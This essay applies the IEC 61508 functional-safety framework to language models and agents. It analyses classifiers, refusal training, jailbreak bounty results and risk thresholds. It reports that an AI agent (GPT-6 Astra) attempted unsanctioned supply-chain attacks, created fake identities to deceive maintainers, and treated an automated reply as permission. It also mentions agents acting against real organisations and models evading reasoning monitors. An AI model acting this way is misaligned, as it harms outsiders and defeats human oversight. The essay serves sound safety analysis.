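An AI that runs the reactor can hurt people only through the reactor, but a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can contribute to harm without being connected to any machinery. Suppose a user asks one how to make a poisonous gas from chemicals sold in shops, and it answers clearly and correctly. The model has answered a technical question well, as its developers built it to do, and the user is more dangerous than if it had malfunctioned and got the chemistry wrong.

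The IEC wrote IEC 61508 for plant and machinery, and a program on a rented server is not obviously either, so applying the standard's terms to a language model is an analogy. The analogy can still be useful because a team that applies the terms has to state where the danger is and what is supposed to contain it. The team first has to decide whether the model is the equipment under control, the control system of some other equipment, or part of a safety-related system. One product may use the same model in all three roles.

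### The model as the equipment

Here the model is the thing that is both useful and risky. Its control system consists of the operator's standing instructions, the software that delivers requests, and the users who type them. The hazard is the model's capacity to give dangerous help. The hazardous event is the model giving that help to someone who will use it.

The team then works through the IEC's list of circumstances. In normal operation, a cleaner asks which products are dangerous to mix, and the answer would be equally useful to a poisoner. Foreseeable misuse includes a teenager who wants to try the mixture out of curiosity, and malevolent action includes a poisoner who claims to be a chemistry teacher. The model doesn't have to fail in any of these cases, so the analysis still covers harmful output that comes from the model's capability.

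The equipment is in a safe state when no dangerous answer can reach the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, describes one way to reach that state. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5, the public version, has additional classifiers, which are programs that detect requests about sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. When one triggers in software that other developers have connected to Fable 5, the request is blocked by default.

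An answer from Opus 4.8 is only as safe as the model itself. Such an answer can still be a safe state in IEC 61508's sense if the remaining risk is acceptable. The reactor trip can wait until the pressure has reached 15 bar, but there is less room for delay here because nobody can take back instructions that a user has copied.

The first hazard analysis leaves out the protection, so it overlooks the harm the protection can do by refusing to answer. A nurse treating a poisoned child, for example, may need the same facts as the poisoner. The analysis can also miss people harmed before the model enters service. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of workers who suffer lasting distress from reading hateful text while they label training data. It can also miss cases where a user might collect the steps of a dangerous procedure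 from several companies' models, each of which contributes only something harmless.

### The agent as a control system

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs or send messages as well as write answers. If an agent administers a company's computer network, the network is the EUC and the agent is its control system. The team asks what harm the network could do if the agent gave it a wrong, late or hostile command.

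The safe state is now a state of the network, which the company might reach by withdrawing the agent's passwords and restoring the last good configuration. Stopping the agent may not be enough, because if it stops halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new database, doctors may be unable to use either database.

The agent's harmful output adds to the EUC risk, but the team counts only harm that comes through the equipment it chose as the EUC. If that equipment is a network and the agent tells its operator how to poison somebody, the analysis leaves out the harm because the advice doesn't pass through the network. The analysis can also leave out harm to other people's equipment.

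A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how serious that second omission could be. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a specified target to attack. Earlier attempts on the target had failed, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the tools and the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns per run, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off.

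In 29% of runs, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to put malicious code into open-source software that the target used and outsiders maintained. It also created fake identities to deceive the maintainers. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted supply-chain attacks in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, attempted none.

If a team had drawn the EUC boundary around the target network, those maintainers would be outside it, like the people who run across the road fifty metres from Fowler's crossing. The reactor's controller cannot start controlling a second reactor, but an agent with internet access can act on systems nobody considered. The team would have to include everything the agent's tools can reach in the EUC, or restrict the tools.

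The test also shows why a team should be careful about counting human approval as protection. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The operator who was supposed to form part of the control system was not there to answer. Astra always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs.

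OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra have to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Analysing the model as equipment reveals the malicious use, and analysing the agent as a control system reveals the unauthorised actions. A team that does only one of these analyses could easily miss the other pathway.

### The model as a screen for another model

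A developer can also use a language model to read another model's answers and block the dangerous ones. The screening model is then part of a safety-related system, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 mainly addresses this use of AI. The safe state is a blocked answer, so letting a dangerous answer through is a dangerous failure, and blocking a harmless one is spurious operation. The team asks how often each happens.

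The split obscures the screen's own ability to produce dangerous information. A screen that can recognise a recipe for a toxic gas may well be able to write one, and that ability could improve greatly without changing any figure in the analysis. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in the text being checked, and the screen writes out a correct recipe while explaining its verdict. If the screen were the equipment under control, the team would have started from that ability as the hazard. Because the screen is a safety-related system, the team instead records the recipe as a failure to meet the specification, along with crashes and garbled verdicts. The recipe might not even count as a dangerous failure, because that label depends on whether the screen can still block what it should.

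Neither of the other placements has this effect. If the model is the equipment, a correct recipe is a hazard of normal operation. If an agent is the control system, a competent attack by the agent is part of the EUC risk, provided that the attack affects the chosen equipment.

The team can find the missing hazard by repeating the analysis with the screen as the equipment, as it would for a carbon dioxide extinguisher. This hazard is also simple to remove. If the surrounding software passes on only "allow" or "block" and discards everything else, the recipe never reaches anybody.

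A harder problem is that the equipment, here an AI model, can respond to being monitored. OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the models to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Still, developers of a screen for a model's output cannot assume that the model will behave the same way when the screen is in place. Engineers can assume this of a chemical reaction when they calculate how often a trip will miss a runaway, because fitting a trip never causes the reaction to produce a lower pressure reading.

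### Khlaaf on safety and alignment

Khlaaf's paper is directly relevant to the example of the poisoner's correct answer. She wrote it for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, when GPT-3 and Bard were current, and it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026. Her main complaint is that AI developers have treated systems as safe because they work as intended.

Engineers distinguish what people want a system to do from the limits that protect others while it does it. In Khlaaf's example, a system requirement is that an automated car must get into the right lane for a turn. A safety requirement derived from it is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

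She then uses a definition of value alignment as designing an AI so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Since stakeholders' intentions and needs are also human values, she concludes that alignment is one kind of system requirement. Evidence of alignment is therefore evidence that the AI does what somebody intended. Safety engineers have to ask instead what harm could come to others from the intent itself or from failures in carrying it out.

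This is close to the reasoning behind IEC 61508. Khlaaf describes safety-related subsystems as reducing the frequency of hazardous events that may arise when a system meets its specifications, and the reactor's gas at 10 bar is that kind of danger.

Khlaaf argues that even well-intentioned specifications lead to harms nobody has explored, so a risk assessment is necessary however good the intent. An alignment researcher could object that a model aligned with human values in general, and not just with its user's wishes, would refuse to help a poisoner. But the example of the poisoner who claims to be a chemistry teacher supports Khlaaf, because a model with excellent values could still believe him if it can't verify who he is.

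Khlaaf's claim that alignment should not count as a subset of safety is less convincing, because AISI's results for Astra show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The standard instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope but did not explicitly exclude the rest. On a literal reading, Astra pursued its goal and harmed outsiders in the process, which is the situation Khlaaf describes. A human tester would probably have understood that strangers' software was off limits, and on that reading Astra departed from the intent of the instructions and was misaligned.

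Souly and colleagues then added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten most provocative scenarios, unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Better specification therefore prevented most of these actions, but the remaining four runs departed from the instructions on any reading. Outsiders would suffer the same harm whether the instructions were unclear or the AI departed from them, so a hazard analysis has to include both cases. Khlaaf's account of safety includes both because it covers failures to meet the intent. Alignment therefore fits the EUC model best as one of the factors that determine the EUC risk, much like the reliability of the reactor's controller.

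### Limiting the analysis by use or by event

It is difficult to set the scope of the analysis for a general-purpose model, because people can use the model for almost anything. Khlaaf argues that the number of applications has made the risk of such models "intractable" to evaluate. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

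Khlaaf's solution borrows a concept from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in clear weather. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Each assessment would consider five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which the hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money.

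Assessors consider the categories in combination. In one of her examples, they assess a program that classifies skin cancer, with health as the application, patients as the users, training data as the source and race as the protected characteristic. They find that the data may contain too few images of darker skin, so the program may dismiss a cancer as benign. A team that considered only average accuracy could easily have missed this hazard.

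The method is practical for somebody who sells one medical tool, but much less practical for the developer of the underlying model. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 application areas and eight main roles for people, which makes 136 pairs before the assessors consider the other three categories.

Malicious users are a bigger problem. An automated car can often detect that it has left the motorway and then slow down or stop, but a model sold for teaching chemistry may get the same question, in the same words, from a student and a poisoner. Declaring poisoning to be outside the domain does nothing to prevent it, and IEC 61508 requires teams to consider foreseeable misuse whatever the intended use. The domain limits the risk only if a safety function keeps the model inside it, and that function needs its own analysis. Khlaaf partly anticipates this, since she wants the domain to help developers understand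 how a system could end up operating outside its limits.

Anthropic instead sets the scope of part of its analysis by hazardous event. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic can then look for any use of the model that might lead to such an event, whoever the user claims to be.

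Anthropic's method of starting from events is closer to IEC 61508, which also works event by event. It is also compatible with Khlaaf's point, because Anthropic is not trying to evaluate every conceivable task. Its weakness is that an event missing from the list gets no assessment. The two methods would work best together, with the model's developer starting from events and the companies that build products on the model starting from uses.

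### Are tests without safeguards estimates of EUC risk?

Owners of dangerous equipment rarely get to observe its EUC risk. AI developers have an advantage here because they can test a model with some of its safeguards switched off. Three tests from 2026 did this in different ways:

| Test | Protection removed | Protection left in place | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons trials (June) | Classifiers and, in most trials, trained refusal | Practical obstacles that the trials did not reproduce | How much the model helps people plan |
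| AISI's supply-chain simulation (September) | Cyber classifiers | The model's own trained behaviour | How often an agent attacks outsiders without authority |
| AISI's Zero Energy exercise (December) | The models' safeguards, and any team responding to the attack | Automated protection on the simulated company's computers | Whether an agent can break in when told to |

Anthropic ran its expert trials on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed. In a chemical trial, seven PhD chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. In a biological trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic attack. They rated the model's help as moderate to high for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

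A third exercise used a beneficial task as a substitute. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours and the final version of Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is some evidence for this, but the exercise doesn't show how large that advantage would have been without the model, because every team had it.

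Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. To turn these capability findings into an EUC risk, Anthropic would also need to know how many people would try to build a chemical or biological weapon and how many would succeed. It discusses the threat qualitatively, and it rates the overall risk as low in both categories with safeguards in place. IEC 61508 allows qualitative estimates, so the lack of numbers is not in itself a departure from the standard.

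The order of the work is a more important difference. Anthropic says it may examine in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already put the necessary safeguards in place, because the answer then matters less to the overall risk. By the same reasoning, a reactor's owner with a good trip would not need to know how often the pressure runs away, even though the trip's target depends on that frequency. Anthropic's approach is reasonable when it assumes the worst, as it did for CB-1, but would be risky if the safeguards were adequate only for a less capable model.

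AISI's 29% for Astra is also only part of a risk estimate. It is how often Astra attempted an attack once it was in a particular dangerous situation, and the team would have to multiply it by how often that situation occurs. If companies run 1,000 such exercises a year and accidentally leave internet access on in one of every 100, Astra would attempt about three attacks a year. If the accident happens once in 10,000 exercises, it would attempt about one every 34 years. These frequencies are invented, and the test provides no information about the real ones. The researchers had also asked for scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour, so 29% may be too high for ordinary accidents.

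Other errors could have made the number of attacks too low or too high. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to get past a simulated login check, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But Astra also detected errors in the simulation, and the researchers believe that recognising it as a simulation may have driven some of the behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI concluded only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt such attacks in the real world.

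In the December exercise, the agents had instructions to break into a simulated company network and obtain an administrator's password data. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The break-in was easier than it would be at a well-defended company, because the simulated company had no security staff to respond, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

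Yet AISI also regards the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A minimum is unsuitable for setting a safety target, which requires an estimate of the EUC risk that is unlikely to be too low. A team that underestimates this risk will specify too little protection.

Switching off protection can also cause the harm the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with the classifiers off and access to the open internet when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's September simulation for Astra avoided this danger but was somewhat less realistic.

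### Fraud and the definition of harm

Poisoning clearly counts as harm under the IEC definition. Fraud is less clear, because the definition covers damage to property, and a pensioner's savings aren't damaged when a swindler takes them. Any illness caused by the distress would count, but a team that included fraud only for that reason would badly underestimate how serious it is. Stolen password data is a similar case, since the company still has the data and its computers still work.

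These are not marginal uses of language models. AISI has developed a method to measure how much the models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

Writing a wider definition is easy. Khlaaf's severity scale, based partly on a US military standard, already includes loss of assets, as well as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm. The calculation of necessary risk reduction would work as well for frauds per year as for burst vessels per year, but it needs a tolerable rate, and nobody has one for frauds that a chatbot makes possible, still less for discrimination. Khlaaf regards the tolerable risk as hard to determine for AI and leaves estimating likelihood to future research. A team could still use the model to look for these hazards and decide what protection should do about them, but it could not yet derive a failure target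 as the reactor's team does.

### Refusal inside the equipment

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the same numerical weights that hold the model's knowledge of chemistry, whereas a classifier is a separate program. If the model is the equipment, trained refusal is protection inside the equipment.

The nearest equivalent at the reactor would be an inhibitor, a chemical mixed into the reactants that slows the reaction when it gets too hot. Engineers could not switch the inhibitor off to see how the reaction behaves without it, so they would have to prepare a different mixture. Anthropic had the same problem and used a different version of the model. Even this version sometimes seemed inclined to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic expected it to perform similarly to the final model but did not compare the two directly.

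It is therefore unclear whether an estimate of EUC risk should include the refusals. If they are protection, the team should remove them, as Anthropic did in most of its trials. If they are part of the equipment's behavior, the team should leave them in and remove only the classifiers, as AISI did with Astra. The same difficulty arose with the drivers on Fowler's road, whose skill could count as control or as protection.

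A team can count trained refusal as part of the model or as a separate risk reduction, as long as it keeps to one choice. Suppose users make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, the model refuses 95% of them, and classifiers independently catch 99% of the dangerous answers that remain. One dangerous answer then gets through every two years, on average. If the team tests the model with its refusals on, it will measure a rate of 50 dangerous answers a year before the classifiers act. That rate already includes the effect of refusal. If the team then claims a further twentyfold reduction for refusal, it counts the refusals twice and wrongly predicts one dangerous answer every 40 years.

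The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A user who disguises a poisoning question as a safety question may get past both the model and the classifier. Further training to improve the model's chemistry may weaken its refusals, so the developer would have to check them again after every change. IEC's reasons for keeping the reactor's trip out of a controller that engineers often retune apply even more strongly here, because nobody can identify the part of the weights that produces refusals and show that a change has not affected it.

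Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the capabilities of Mythos 5 without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers would stay on Anthropic's computers, but trained refusal would go with the stolen model. This is an advantage of having protection inside the equipment, although the thieves could try to train the refusal away.

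### Does removing a capability count as inherently safe design?

At the reactor, inherently safe design could mean a gas supply that never exceeds 18 bar. The closest equivalent for a language model is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data before training. Training the model to refuse doesn't qualify, because the knowledge is still in the model.

In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering, in protein models whose weights anyone can download, was "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on new data. Someone with the weights and suitable data might therefore be able to restore the capability. A low-pressure gas supply would have the same weakness if its owner left a high-pressure pipe with a matching connector beside it, because the design would be inherently safe only as long as nobody connected that pipe.

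Whether filtering removes the hazard therefore depends on who controls the model afterwards. If the developer keeps the weights and doesn't let users train the model on new data, the capability stays out and the comparison with the 18-bar supply holds. If anyone can download the weights, IEC's requirement to consider malevolent action covers a user who retrains the model. Filtering then reduces the risk, perhaps greatly, but the team can't treat the hazard as gone.

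Tools can also undo the removal, because a model trained without a recipe may still retrieve one through web search. Participants in Anthropic's biological trials generally had a model version with search and research tools. The team would have to assess the model together with its tools, just as it would assess the reactor's vessel together with its feed line.

For an agent, removing access may be simpler than removing knowledge. If the computers Astra worked on had no internet connection, it could not attack outside software, even if it knew how. AISI's added sentence about scope was a much weaker measure because it relied on the agent to follow it, and in four of 49 runs the agent did not. That sentence resembles the warning sign at the reactor, which IEC ranks last in priority.

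Removing a capability has a drawback that removing the 18-bar supply may not, because the dangerous knowledge is often useful. Anthropic could have avoided the hazards that Mythos 5 added by making Opus 4.8 its most capable model for everyone. Instead it kept the new capability, put classifiers in front of it for the public and planned to open its biological abilities to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows that the company did the same in September. In IEC's terms, Anthropic chose protective devices over inherently safe design, so the public's safety from those added hazards depends on how well the devices work.

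## Can AI safeguards be rated as safety functions are?

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and adds a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the model is the equipment under control, both safeguards serve the single safety function of keeping dangerous answers from reaching users. The company can try to work out a SIL for them, as the reactor's owner does for the trip.

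### One dangerous answer a year

Suppose users make 1,000 hazardous requests a year, the model wrongly answers one in 100 of them, and the filter misses one dangerous answer in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, the number of dangerous answers that get through is:

1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 a year

That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour. Hazardous requests come much more often than once a year, so the hourly scale applies. SIL 1, the lowest level on that scale, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and the safeguards' rate is about 11 times that limit.

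The safeguards look much better on the scale for rare demands. Together they fail on one request in 1,000, which would be in the SIL 2 range if a hazardous request came only once a year. The number of requests matters so much because a filter fails differently from the reactor's trip. A broken trip stays broken until somebody repairs it, so extra demands hardly matter once demands are frequent. The filter misses one answer and catches the next, so the number of dangerous answers grows with the number of hazardous requests. If the chatbot attracted ten times as many hazardous requests, ten dangerous answers a year would get through with the same software. An hourly rating therefore describes the filter and its users together, and the company would have to recalculate it as the service grew.

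To reach SIL 1 with 1,000 requests a year, the two safeguards together could fail on no more than about one request in 11,400. A failure rate that misses this target can still be useful, because other industries grade software that fails much more often. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares several scales and puts roughly 10⁻⁴ failures an hour at the third-lowest of six assurance levels for air traffic software.

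The result also depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If the filter misses half of the answers that get past refusal, five dangerous answers a year reach users, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. This can happen even if the safeguards share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why, using programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

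The same effect could produce the five dangerous answers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are disguised, and the model answers ten of these and refuses the other 900 requests. If testers ran the filter on dangerous answers to all 1,000 requests, it would miss 50 from the disguised requests and 50 from the rest. Both safeguards then have the average failure rates assumed above, one in 100 and one in ten. But the ten answers that reach the filter all come from disguised requests, and it misses half of them. Testers who measured each safeguard separately would predict one dangerous answer a year instead of five, so they also need to test the filter on answers that have got past refusal.

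### What can failure-free tests show?

Testers who want 99% confidence that a safeguard fails on fewer than one request in 1,000 need about 4,600 trials without a failure. If the true failure probability were exactly 0.001, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers want this chance to be no more than 1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives *n* ≥ 4,603

A worse safeguard would be even less likely to pass them all. If the safeguard fails one trial, the testers need about 6,600 trials in total to make the same claim. To support SIL 1 for the chatbot, they need about 52,600 trials without a failure.

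Littlewood and Strigini show that failure-free operation cannot practically provide enough evidence for the most critical software. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Civil aircraft must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. To have an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch the software run without failing for 10⁹ hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

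According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but Part 7 notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that they had set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. Faster computers have made much longer tests practical, but doubts about whether the test equipment works and whether the method of judging the results is right then become more important.

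A chatbot company can easily run 52,600 trials, but it is harder to make the test cases statistically representative of real use. The reactor's pressure will probably run away next year for much the same reasons as it did last year, whereas people who want a dangerous answer change their requests when one fails and tell others what worked. Suppose the filter passes all 4,600 trials, and a week later somebody finds a type of request that it always misses and publishes it. For everyone who reads about it, the failure probability is now close to 1. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their 99% confidence applies to a mix of requests that people no longer make.

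The company can retrain the filter to catch the new requests, but then it has to repeat the tests. Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

### How well do Anthropic's classifiers work?

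Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of filters that guard its Claude models. These filters, called "constitutional classifiers", are AI models trained on examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Refusing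 that much can itself make a system safer, just as keeping a reactor shut down nearly half the time would.

The researchers then built a less strict version for chemical weapons and tested it on machine-generated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

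Anthropic also opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first success came on the sixth day, so a five-day test would have recorded no complete success despite its size.

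In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems. They counted an attack method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
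|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe inside the model that refers suspicious cases to a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe in the last system applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

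One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, can't be treated as a probability of failure on demand, even though that figure would be better than SIL 4 requires. Most attempts were steps in a search, and the count leaves out attacks that answered five questions or fewer. Most importantly, an attacker who has found a working method can use it repeatedly. The time taken to find the method is more informative, and for this vulnerability it was 30 hours. People rate safes in a similar way, by how long a skilled burglar needs to open them.

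The number of vulnerabilities found is also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the last system were no better than the first, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be about 3.7, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the third system, that chance would be nearly half. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is greater. The cost saving is much better established than the gain in robustness. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

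On a sample of requests from the 2025 attackers, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. This rate was low, probably because many attackers had altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Refusal training reduced it only to 14%, stopping about one in eight of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding a filter on requests reduced the rate to 2%, and adding a second filter, on answers, reduced it to 0.5%. The chatbot calculation's assumption that refusal stops 99 in 100 requests may be reasonable for plain requests, but it is far too optimistic for determined attackers.

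Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining the probe with an external filter stopped more attacks than combining two external filters. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with a filter's scores than two filters' scores were with each other, and the probe and filter failed less often on the same requests. A reactor designer might use two different kinds of pressure sensor for the same reason. However, the probe reads numbers inside the model it guards, and those numbers will change if the company retrains the model. The probe therefore adds diversity but is less separate from the model than an external filter is.

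The tests also had the two problems that Littlewood and Strigini warned about. In the 2025 bounty programme, an installation error let users see up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged an answer, much like a valve that closes too slowly. The most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. In the public trial, an automated grader decided whether answers were detailed enough to be harmful, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of its results, or 2.6 in 1,000, would have changed if it had run the grader again. A grader with this error rate can't by itself support a claim that a filter fails on fewer than one request in 1,000.

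### When does a wrongful refusal do harm?

Blocking a harmless request is spurious operation, so under IEC's definition it counts as a safe failure even when the user needed the answer.

The 0.05% in the table comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, it is the share of all traffic refused, which could include some dangerous requests. The paper's comparison also shows a smaller drop of about a third, from 0.073% for the older design. The second and third systems refused less than the final one.

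A refusal rate of 0.05% can still mean many wrongful refusals, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million requests a year, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and the filter blocks 5,000. Even if those 5,000 included every hazardous request, the other 4,000 would be wrongful refusals.

Most wrongful refusals would only annoy someone. One does harm when the user, such as a nurse treating a poisoned child, needs the answer urgently and can't get it elsewhere. If one in 1,000 led to an injury, there would be four injuries a year. Assuming independence, only one dangerous answer a year reaches a user, and most people who receive one may never act on it. The filter could then cause more injuries than it prevents, at least until one of the rare dangerous answers led to a mass poisoning.

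The average rate of wrongful refusals also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the filters did. If all 5,000 refusals fell on the 1% of requests about chemistry and medicine, the filter would refuse 5% of those. A company that wanted to limit wrongful refusals for these users would need a separate target for them.

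Under IEC 61508, the reactor's team calculates the tolerable rate of missed runaways before anyone designs the trip. The filters' developers instead started by limiting refusals. Sharma and colleagues capped the rate of wrongful refusals on collections of test conversations, then caught as many attacks as they could within that cap. Cunningham and colleagues likewise tuned most of their filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is a sensible way to build a product people will use, but it sets no limit in advance on the rate of missed attacks.

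A company can also make each wrongful refusal less harmful without changing the filter. If an older model answers in place of the newer one, as in Anthropic's apps for Claude Fable 5, the nurse still gets some help. The filter could also refer medical emergencies to a poison centre.

### Setting a tolerable risk for AI

The reactor's target came from a tolerable risk of one accident in 5,000 years. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, such as Anthropic's CB-1, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes adding risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability of a given amount of harm.

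They describe two uses for a risk threshold. A company can compare its risk estimate with the threshold before it releases a model. It can also use the risk threshold to choose a capability threshold, by setting out the ways a model could lead to harm and then finding the level of capability at which the risk would be too high without particular safeguards. The second use is close to IEC 61508's hazard analysis and its calculation of necessary risk reduction.

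The chatbot example shows what a risk threshold would add. Suppose society tolerates 10⁻³ serious attacks a year from such a service, and one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to an attack. Without safeguards, the chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers a year, causing 0.1 attacks. If the safeguards let five through, the rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the threshold even though the safeguards don't reach SIL 1. But if one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to an attack, the same five answers cause 5 × 10⁻³ attacks a year, five times the threshold. The company therefore needs to know how often a dangerous answer leads to an attack, which nobody can currently tell it.

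Koessler and colleagues consider this the main objection to their proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments know more about the attackers. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They also want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and smaller harms to improve the risk estimates.

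They still see advantages in a threshold. It puts different dangers on one scale, so a company doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect another. A company that sets the threshold in advance can't decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. And because the threshold doesn't specify the safeguards, developers can replace them with better ones.

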